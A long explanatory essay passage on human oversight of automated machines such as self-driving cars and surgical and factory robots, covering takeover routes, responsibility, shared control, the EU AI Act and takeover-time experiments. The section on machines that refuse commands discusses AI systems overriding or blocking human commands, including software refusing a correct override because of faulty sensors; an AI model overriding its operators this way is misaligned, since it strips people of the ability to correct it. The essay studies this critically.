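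Giving operators more time is often a better remedy than giving them more practice. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem-solvers when they weren't under time pressure. She accepted manual shutdown for a process that can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but wanted a reliable automatic response for one that can fail within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said that nobody should build the process. That condition is stricter than most rules for self-driving cars, which allow software to drive at 130 kilometres per hour and to stop in a live lane as a last resort.

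Some later writers think that Bainbridge's successors learned the wrong lesson. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating variation in how people work as a liability, when procedures, training and automation would rarely succeed without people who adapt them to circumstances. This is a good reason to keep people involved in the work, but a weaker reason to keep someone who only waits for an emergency, because people need to know the circumstances to adapt to them. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend on critical technology and used case studies to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. One way around the difficulty is to keep the person working throughout the task with the machine's help, an approach that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has developed into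 a design framework.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

The third argument is about responsibility, and it would apply even to a machine that rarely failed:

1. When a machine seriously harms someone, some person should be answerable.
2. It is fair to hold people answerable only for what they could control.
3. Therefore, some person must have control over what the machine does.
4. Therefore, a person must be able to take over.

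Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a person can control a machine's behaviour without being there to take over. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of control that allows for this. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing. The paper also applies the idea to civilian machines such as self-driving cars, and sets two necessary conditions for such control.

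The *tracking* condition requires that a machine's behaviour respond to the human reasons relevant in the situation, and that it would have responded correctly if the facts had been different. One illustration is an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a bone-milling robot that can't tell a ligament from bone can't respond to the surgeon's reason for sparing the ligament. The robot and surgeon together can respond to it, but only while the surgeon keeps watch.

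Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the machine must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one meets both requirements. Something similar could happen if a carmaker knew the limits of its system and left responsibility to a driver who didn't know them.

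A driverless taxi could meet both of these conditions with nobody able to take over, if its engineers and operator understood it well and accepted responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count changes to the road, such as separate lanes for automated vehicles, as a way to improve control. But a person in the driver's seat who lacks the information, time or ability to respond doesn't provide meaningful control. They reject the idea that being "in the loop" is enough and give the example of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

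The account is hard to use as a test, though, because it does not specify how reliably a machine must respond, or to whose reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about both. A company could probably always name an engineer who understands its vehicle, but a court or the public might not accept that engineer as answerable for a particular crash.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technical system and of the people who built and managed it.

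One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

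Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. But although they had a great deal of power to override the plant, they had very little of the information they needed to do it well. Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Maintenance staff had left a valve closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed it. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

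Three Mile Island therefore counts against a takeover route, because the override caused harm and the people who used it took most of the blame. Better instruments would have helped with both problems, so the case doesn't show that the operators should have had no controls. But it does defeat one use of the argument from responsibility, because an employer or manufacturer can't make an outcome controllable by appointing someone to answer for it. Bainbridge noted that the public may refuse to accept a high-risk system with no human component. A person whom a company keeps mainly for that reason is in an especially poor position when something goes wrong.

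The law can move the blame towards the people with control, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does by protecting the user-in-charge. Even with no person in the vehicle, a company may still argue that its software behaved reasonably and that nobody was at fault.

### Machines that refuse a command

The operators at Three Mile Island could shut off pumps that the plant needed. A different design might have refused the command. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that machines that work with people should sometimes refuse commands, using guide dogs as the model. A trained guide dog stays where it is if a blind person tells it to go forward when a car is coming.

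She builds on a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the person's safety, interprets the person's immediate goal, and infers how they plan to achieve it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the machine asks for clarification, proposes an alternative or, if necessary, refuses. A guide robot might safely make the next turn its user asks for but recognise that the route leads to a dangerous crossing, and so suggest another route early.

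Some machines already refuse human commands in a simple way. For example, a car may ignore a driver's dangerous input, as Regulation No. 157 allows. There is a good case for refusal when the machine has better information than the person and there is too little time to consult them.

Refusing a human override is much harder to defend when the machine's information is wrong, which is when an override is most valuable. If a car's sensors miss a cyclist and the driver swerves, the same faulty data may make the swerve appear unnecessary and dangerous, and the software would then block it.

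Which command the machine refuses also matters. A guide dog that won't cross the road leaves its handler on the pavement, usually a safe place to reconsider. A robot that refused to stop would give a person no such chance, so factory rules give the emergency stop priority over every other command. Refusing to stop can sometimes be safer, as when someone orders a car to stop on a level crossing. In one of Mirsky's examples, a surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses while a person is using it to suture. The pause could protect the patient, or it could hold the instruments still just when the surgeon needs them to control the bleeding.

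Mirsky would at first limit disobedience to machines that fully share their users' goals, work within clearly defined boundaries and leave ultimate control with their human designers. She considers it riskier in surgery than in navigation because surgery's goals are more complex and feedback may be slow. She also warns that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get past its safeguards. Under these limits, however, designers can keep ultimate control by setting the conditions for refusal in advance, while the surgeon or driver has no final say during the operation or drive.

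### When an override does more good than harm

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and its figures don't come from any real machine. Suppose that a machine makes an error in a fraction *e* of its actions, and that a person corrects a fraction *c* of those errors in time. The person also sometimes overrides a correct action and causes harm, which happens in a fraction *h* of correct actions. If every error costs the same, the override reduces harm only when

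e × c > (1 − e) × h

If a machine makes errors in 1% of its actions and a person corrects half of them, the person prevents 50 of the 100 errors in 10,000 actions. The person would cancel this benefit by harmfully overriding 50 of the 9,900 correct actions, or about 0.5%.

Suppose the machine improves until it errs in only 0.01% of its actions. A million actions again include 100 errors, of which the person prevents 50, but they now also include 999,900 correct actions that the person could spoil. The break-even rate falls to about 0.005%, or one harmful override in every 20,000 correct actions. A person who made the old machine safer could therefore make the new one more dangerous without performing any worse.

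| Machine error rate | Errors corrected in time | Cost of an uncorrected error, compared with a harmful override | Break-even rate of harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Equal | About 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 50% | Equal | About 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10% | Equal | About 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 20 times as high | About 0.1% |

Bainbridge's objection makes the result worse for the human override. If the person gets less practice as the machine improves, *c*, the share of errors they correct in time, falls along with the machine's error rate, *e*. If they correct only a tenth of errors in time, the limit drops to about 0.001%.

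The result can easily reverse when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A needless stop in a factory loses a little production, while a robot error that nobody stops can crush someone, so a stop button is worth having even if workers often press it for no good reason. Grabbing the wheel of a moving car can cause a crash as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, so the harms are close to equal, as in the first example. The model therefore supports making low-harm stops widely available and being much more cautious about takeovers at speed.

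The same calculation can help judge machines that refuse commands. Suppose that software on the 0.01% machine blocks 80% of harmful overrides but only 10% of useful corrections. The person could then attempt harmful overrides in about 0.0225% of correct actions before doing more harm than good, more than four times the original limit of 0.005%. But if faulty sensors cause the software to block 80% of useful corrections too, the limit falls back to 0.005%. The software improves on the original limit only if it blocks a larger share of harmful overrides than of useful corrections.

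The model's main weakness is that it treats *c* and *h* as separate. A supervisor who intervenes at the first sign of trouble will probably correct more errors but also spoil more correct actions. Training and better displays can improve both figures, while telling someone to be more vigilant may only exchange one kind of error for the other.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures suited to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

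- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to report;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

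The article doesn't require that a person be able to finish the task, so it calls for correction and a safe stop more clearly than for a takeover. Both it and Article 26 partly address Bainbridge's concern. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article specifies how often those people must practise.

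Of the three kinds of machine, Article 14 applies directly only to some surgical robots. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose built-in AI is subject to the high-risk rules. The rules cover a surgical robot if its AI is a safety component or is itself the medical device, and if an independent body has to assess the product. A commercial successor to SRT-H, which operates through learned policies, would almost certainly qualify. A console robot that only scales down the surgeon's movements by a fixed ratio probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act.

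The 2026 amendments delayed these duties until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AI that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Manufacturers and regulators may disagree about that exception. For example, software that moves an endoscope may seem only to assist the surgeon, but a wrong movement could hide a bleeding vessel or injure tissue.

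Industrial robots fall outside Article 14 because the July amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products that the Act leaves mainly to their own sector's laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, that applying both laws might lead to overlaps. Human oversight of AI in factory robots will therefore depend on requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

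Motor vehicles have been in Section B since the Act was adopted in 2024. The Commission must take the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, but Article 14 doesn't bind carmakers directly, and no date has been set for it to do so. In Europe, the duty to let a person take over a self-driving car still comes from vehicle regulations such as No. 157.

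## How several control modes can extend human ability instead of replacing it

A takeover route keeps a person in reserve until the machine fails. Designers can instead have the person work throughout the task while the machine adds strength, steadiness or speed. This avoids much of the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge, but it extends the person's ability only if they still control parts of the task that matter. The usual scales of automation don't show clearly which parts those are.

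### From one scale to four

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked automation on ten levels while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Later writers usually shorten the list to something like this:

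1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
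9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

A bone-milling robot is close to level 5, because it cuts once the surgeon has approved the plan. Waymo's remote advice doesn't fit any level, because the person makes the suggestion and the software approves or rejects it, which reverses the roles in levels 4 and 5. The list also mixes different criteria, since levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person, while the lower levels differ in who decides.

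*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic.

A navigation app gathers traffic data and works out routes automatically, but the driver picks a route and drives it. A simple welding robot gathers little information and chooses nothing, but it carries out the whole movement. Averaging automation across the four stages could put both near the middle of a single scale, even though only the robot carries out the movement itself.

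The four stages describe a machine better than a single number does, but they may not help designers predict how well people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning say that models from human-factors research had little success in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics also faulted the original ten levels for giving no guidance on design, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant them to.

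### High automation with high human control

A single scale implies that every gain in automation costs the person some control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this and measures automation and human control on separate axes. He illustrates the four combinations with devices that give pain relief to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
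|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes prevents doses from following too closely | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdoses, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals | The machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |

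In the top right-hand design, the patient signals how much it hurts, which only they know, and the software handles the pharmacology. Shneiderman usually aims for this combination of human control and automation, but not for airbags, which have to inflate before anyone could approve it, or for pianos, which people want to play themselves.

He also thinks that a design can give too much control to either the automation or the person. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push the nose down based on readings from one sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual and did not train them to switch to manual override. Two crashes killed 346 people. As an example of a useful limit on human control, aircraft have an interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, because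 using it in the air could only be a mistake.

Shneiderman's everyday examples are persuasive partly because the person and the machine control different things. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), a thermostat gives a homeowner better control of the room's temperature by taking over the boiler, which the homeowner never wanted to operate. But when a person and a machine try to control the same thing at the same time, such as the angle of a car's front wheels, more control for one means less for the other. Sheridan made a similar objection in 1995, when he asked whether "human-centred automation" was a contradiction in terms.

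People also disagree about where a machine belongs on the axes of human control and automation. Shneiderman presents surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots, reviewed his later book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She uses the da Vinci as an example of high human control with *low* automation. The classification depends on whether scaling down a surgeon's movements counts as automation. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of both control and automation. Without them, it is hard to refute a designer who claims that a product ranks high on both.

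### Dividing control task by task

Shneiderman offers a more practical method, which starts from four types of control.

*Degree of control* is how much help a person accepts with a particular task. A driver may let the car park itself but prefer to steer everywhere else.

Shneiderman uses *shared control* to mean that the person controls some features while the computer handles others, as when a photographer frames the picture and the camera sets the focus. Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that the person and the computer act on the same task at once.

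*Time frames of control* separate quick decisions from slow ones. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, and pilots control the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers use recorded engine data to decide on maintenance from week to week.

*Evolution of control* means that the division of control between human and machine changes as machines improve. Early automatic gearboxes performed poorly, and drivers took decades to accept them. Drivers of automatic cars can still take control on steep hills or icy roads.

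The designer then decides who should control each task. The table shows these decisions for one machine from each setting.

| Task | Hand-guided factory arm | Mako knee robot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Worker decides where the box goes | Surgeon approves the planned cuts | Passenger chooses the destination |
| Choosing the path | Worker | Surgeon, within the boundary | Software |
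| Moving | Worker steers; robot bears the weight | Surgeon moves the tool; robot resists at the boundary | Software |
| Noticing trouble | Worker, with the robot's safety sensors | Surgeon | Software |
| Resolving it | Worker | Surgeon | Software, sometimes with remote advice |
| Stopping | Worker releases the control | Surgeon releases the trigger | Software; passenger can ask it to pull over |

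In his list for cars, Shneiderman assigned lane following mostly to the software and encounters with emergency vehicles entirely to the driver, who might have to obey an officer's hand signals. Driverless taxis now handle such encounters, though not always well, as in the case of the ambulance in Austin.

The passenger in the taxi controls only the first row, which gives them control over the trip but not the driving. Shneiderman counts route selection among the tasks of driving, and it matters to the passenger, who might want to avoid a toll or a frightening road. But someone who gives an address to a human taxi driver isn't driving, and the same is true when software drives. The passenger decides something once every half an hour, which is too seldom to respond to a cyclist who can swerve into the car's path within a second.

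Shneiderman seems to accept this, since his diagram places the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation with "inadequate human control". He expects drivers to have less to do as cars improve, while regional centres manage the flow of thousands of vehicles and change road speeds to suit the weather. His remedy, then, isn't always to give control back to the person in the car. People in an organisation would have control instead, though to a passenger this might seem no different from having no human control.

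### Blending two commands

When a person and a machine both steer, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

command = a × human input + (1 − a) × machine input

The weight *a* ranges from 0 to 1. The person steers alone at 1, the machine steers alone at 0, and they share control at any value in between. For this one variable, the formula is equivalent to the old single scale, because increasing the person's weight reduces the machine's by the same amount.

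Suppose a box falls off a lorry into the middle of the lane. The driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left to go round it, while the software steers 10 degrees to the right. Either plan would work. If *a* is 0.5, the two commands cancel out and the car drives straight into the box. If *a* is 0.8, the car steers 6 degrees left, which may not be enough. An average of two safe plans can be unsafe, so a system that blends commands needs a way to detect when the human and the software are following different plans.

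A designer can fix *a* in advance, let the driver adjust it, or let the software vary it with the situation. The last option has the advantage that the software could give itself more weight when the driver seems drowsy. But it also lets the software decide how much an override counts, which carries the same risk as letting it refuse commands. Faulty sensors could lead it to give the driver's input less weight just when the driver has seen the box.

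*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) argues that blending gives the machine final authority over steering, because the driver's input passes through the software before it reaches the wheels. The paper suggests this may work where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly. Blending also hides the machine's contribution unless the designer adds feedback, and drivers can be forced to relearn how the car responds when the relationship between steering wheel and tyres changes.

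In surgery, it can be useful to hide the robot's contribution from the surgeon. Researchers have worked on robots that move the instruments in time with a beating heart, while the surgeon sees a still image and operates as if the heart weren't moving. The robot adds its correction to the surgeon's commands without interfering with them. The benefit would be lost if the surgeon felt every heartbeat through the handles.

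### Force feedback on a wheel or handle

For driving, Abbink and colleagues prefer to combine the driver's and the software's efforts as forces on the steering wheel. A motor gently turns the wheel towards the software's chosen path, and the driver can go along with it or push against it. Engineers call this *haptic* shared control, from the Greek for touch. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, so its position always shows where the car is going. In the example of the fallen box, the driver would feel the steering wheel pull to the right and could pull harder to the left.

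The same approach works on an accelerator pedal. Adaptive cruise control normally brakes and accelerates by itself to keep a set distance from the car in front. Abbink's group used the same sensors to make the pedal push back against the driver's foot as the gap closes. In one test on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, drivers preferred this kind of pedal to cruise control, mainly because they were tired of switching cruise control off and on in slow traffic.

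Mako's resistance at the edge of the planned cut is another case. Researchers have also generated such boundaries from live microscope video during eye surgery, to stop the surgeon from pressing too far through a membrane on the retina.

Force feedback makes conflicts easier to notice, but somebody still has to choose how hard the machine pushes. A tired driver may ignore a push that is too weak, but too strong a push prevents the driver from overcoming the machine's mistaken command. A limit that suits a strong driver may also be too high for a frail one.

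De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a disagreement they had debated in front of students for ten years. Abbink argues that a driver who constantly feels the machine's steering learns what the system can do, stays in practice and notices when it fails. De Winter replies that the forces can be too small to feel when the driver is already on the right path, so the driver can't always tell whether the system is on. He adds that if the software steers to overtake when the driver doesn't want to, the two push against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off.

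Experiments can test which of them is right about performance. Abbink and colleagues admit that they and other researchers have mostly tested shared control on the tasks they built it for, which hides its weaknesses.

Abbink's rule for choosing between shared and traded control is persuasive, however. He would share control while the driver is responsible for the automation's failures, and trade it once the manufacturer is willing to take responsibility. That would rule out a company selling a car that steers itself, letting the driver's attention drift and then holding the driver responsible.

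### What extra modes cost

Each additional mode is one more that a person can misread. A *mode error* is an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another, such as taking a foot off the pedals in the belief that cruise control is on. De Winter and colleagues, citing Sarter and Woods (1995), write that these errors become more likely when a machine has many modes and when it can change mode without a command from the person. A car with four functions that can each be on or off has 16 combinations. A driver may notice that one function has switched off but assume that the other three are still working.

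Designers can reduce this confusion by offering fewer modes, displaying the active one clearly and preventing the machine from changing it unasked. The factory key switch does all three, because each position allows one mode and only a person can turn it. Regulation No. 157 similarly prevents a car from switching itself to a lesser mode after the driver takes the wheel. Force feedback helps less than its supporters hoped. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which guides the steering wheel with small forces, still needs status lights and warnings.

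Adding modes also means more training, because people have to learn how to switch between modes as well as how to use each one. Two modes allow two possible switches, one in each direction, and five allow 20. Designers often reserve the difficult modes for specialists, as Waymo does with its tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder. That won't work for a private car, because anyone with the keys can use every mode.

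Guidance can also interfere with learning. De Winter cites research on motor skills which found that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn and may hold them back. Teaching hospitals could therefore switch off a robot's guidance for part of a surgeon's training, though this would take more time.

The third problem is deciding in advance whose command wins when two parties can act at once. The answer may differ from task to task. On a factory robot, the emergency stop overrides every other command. For machines that share decisions, Abbink and colleagues propose that in a conflict the person should always have the time and ability to influence what the machine does. In one of their examples, a wheelchair controlled through brain signals should announce its next turn early enough for the user to overrule it. This rule is sensible for a wheelchair, but a car with half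 a second to avoid a pedestrian can't give a person that time.

In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recommends the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot. In a car that blends the driver's commands with the software's, the recorder would need to store both inputs and the value of *a*. If it stored only the final steering angle, investigators couldn't tell after an accident whether the driver or the software had steered into the box.

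### Augmentation, automation and who gains

Economists distinguish augmentation from automation by how a machine affects demand for people's work. Automation replaces the labour that used to do a task, while augmentation makes workers' labour more valuable, as a hand-guided factory arm can.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that society puts too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that augment them. He gives two main reasons. First, workers whom a machine could replace lose the power to bargain for a share of what it produces, while workers whom it makes more productive remain indispensable. Second, imitation limits what a society can gain. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job of their time, they would have had plenty of pottery and leisure, but vaccines would still not have existed. He thinks companies and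 researchers nevertheless lean towards replacement, partly because the United States taxes income from capital less than income from labour.

The distinction between extending and replacing human ability is hard to apply because the same machine can do both, depending on whose ability one considers. If a robot lets each surgeon do twice as many knee replacements and the number of patients stays the same, hospitals need half as many hours of surgeons' time. The robot augments the surgeons who keep their jobs and replaces the others. A driverless taxi replaces a driver, but it may also let a blind passenger travel alone for the first time.

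The case for full automation is based on the fact that an expert with better equipment can help only the people they have time to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients in a region need an operation and its surgeons can treat 400. A robot that makes the surgeons 20% more productive raises that to 480, and if 98% of operations succeed, about 470 patients benefit. A machine that needed no surgeon could treat all 1,000 and, even with a 95% success rate, would help 950.

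No such surgical machine exists, and the result depends on the shortage of surgeons. In a region with enough surgeons for everyone, the augmented surgeons would help 980 patients and the machine 950, so replacing the surgeons would do harm. The argument for full automation is strongest where patients would otherwise have no expert, and weakest in well-staffed teaching hospitals, where new surgical robots are usually introduced first.

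De Winter argues that critics of automation focus on the crashes it causes and neglect the ones it prevents. He also argues that a system that waits for a driver's input is slowed by the driver's reaction time. For this reason, operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants already have to refrain from intervening in some emergencies.

Shneiderman argues that people lose something when a machine does everything for them, even if it does it well. He compares a household robot that clears an older person's table with a small dishwasher built into the table, which the person can load without getting up. He prefers the dishwasher because it preserves the person's sense of being able to manage. That is a good reason to offer the dishwasher to someone who can still lift a plate, but a poor reason to withhold the robot from someone who can't, or a driverless car from someone who will never be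 able to drive.

Counting the people helped doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's worry about power, though. If one company owned the only machine that could operate without a surgeon, it could set a price too high for the 520 patients the surgeons never reached.

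## Experiments: how quickly and how well people take over

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car normally gives its driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it begins to stop by itself. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people can put down a phone, look up and work out what the traffic is doing. Researchers have measured this mainly in driving simulators, where drivers who react too late don't get hurt. Experiments in surgery have concentrated on whether surgeons notice that a machine's suggestion is wrong, which they must do before they have a reason to override it.

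### How long drivers take

Some takeovers aren't urgent. A car approaching its motorway exit, for example, can ask the driver to take over well in advance. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in unhurried situations like this, using a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. The drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). When they had been reading, they took longer and their times varied more.

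At 70 mph a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver could probably have reacted faster, since nothing forced them to hurry. But a carmaker that plans around the average takeover time would not give such drivers enough time. At this speed, a car that followed Regulation No. 157 could come to a stop about 18 seconds after asking the driver to take over, before the slowest driver had taken the wheel.

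Eriksson also warns against the opposite mistake of using experiments on emergencies to set the warning time for routine exits. With only seven seconds' notice, a driver may swerve, brake hard or change lanes suddenly. That is acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but on a routine exit it needlessly endangers other road users.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was counted from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In another, people had no reason to be as quick because they were given a 60-second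 countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds.

Some of the 129 experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s |
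| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five studies or fewer, but the effect of a handheld device is better established. Zhang and colleagues also cite a separate experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the signal. This supports letting drivers watch a film on the car's screen, which the car can switch off, but forbidding them to hold a phone. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although several of the experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

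Many drivers take longer than the 2.72-second average, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't establish how much time is safe. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nevertheless describes the average as generally considered the minimum time that a driver needs to regain control safely. The same paper reports tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping couldn't handle. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' collection needed more time than that, so only a driver who was already watching the road and didn't wait for the request could have kept either car in its lane.

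At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels 30.6 metres per second, so it covers about 153 metres during a five-second takeover. The table gives the distances for other takeover times at the same speed.

| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Warning before the two tested cars left their lanes | 15 m |
| 2.72 s | Average in Zhang and colleagues | 83 m |
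| 5 s | Example above | 153 m |
| 10 s | Minimum wait under Regulation No. 157 | 306 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 785 m |

The software usually keeps driving during this time, so the delay is dangerous only if the car reaches something the software can't handle before the driver responds. Five seconds is harmless when the driver is needed for an exit two kilometres away, but if there is a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead that the software can't avoid, the car reaches it at about the moment the driver first touches the brake.

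### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two main definitions. Some researchers measure until the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

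The time people need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one situation to another, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this movement is closer to a reflex. The time people need to decide what to do depends on the traffic, so a car that checks only for hands on the wheel doesn't measure the part of the response that varies most.

Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver has understood the problem. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. They could count as quick and successful in a study that measured only takeover times. The paper distinguishes a separate phase in which the driver resolves the situation and settles back into manual driving. It also cites experiments in which drivers found this almost impossible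 in some situations. The researchers who ran those experiments recommended that the car stop by itself without first asking the driver to take over. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion in 1983 about industrial processes that can fail within seconds.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation would not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to act.

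The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a group of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines two kinds of obstacle, a bag and a car, and drivers may be more willing to hit a bag.

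Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but didn't realise they had to act. A gaze-monitoring camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive, and a steering-wheel sensor would have detected their hands. These devices are good at detecting a driver who has turned round to talk to a child, but they can't detect that a driver who is looking straight ahead is waiting for the car to brake.

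All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars, which sells similar driver assistance. They concluded that a system should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. This is similar to Abbink's rule that drivers should share control for as long as they are responsible for the automation's failures.

Manual drivers also tend to act before a hazard has fully developed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off Level 2 automation than when they drove themselves. They also came closer to a collision, measured by the time left before impact if nothing changed. Most manual drivers responded early, for instance to a pedestrian near the road. A takeover time measured from the moment of danger does not capture this difference, because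 a manual driver may already have slowed down by then.

### How much warning to give

Seven seconds is a common choice for the time between the takeover request and the point where the system can no longer continue. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation, and another which found that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real traffic. Recommendations in the articles they reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

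Liang and colleagues split the warning time into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

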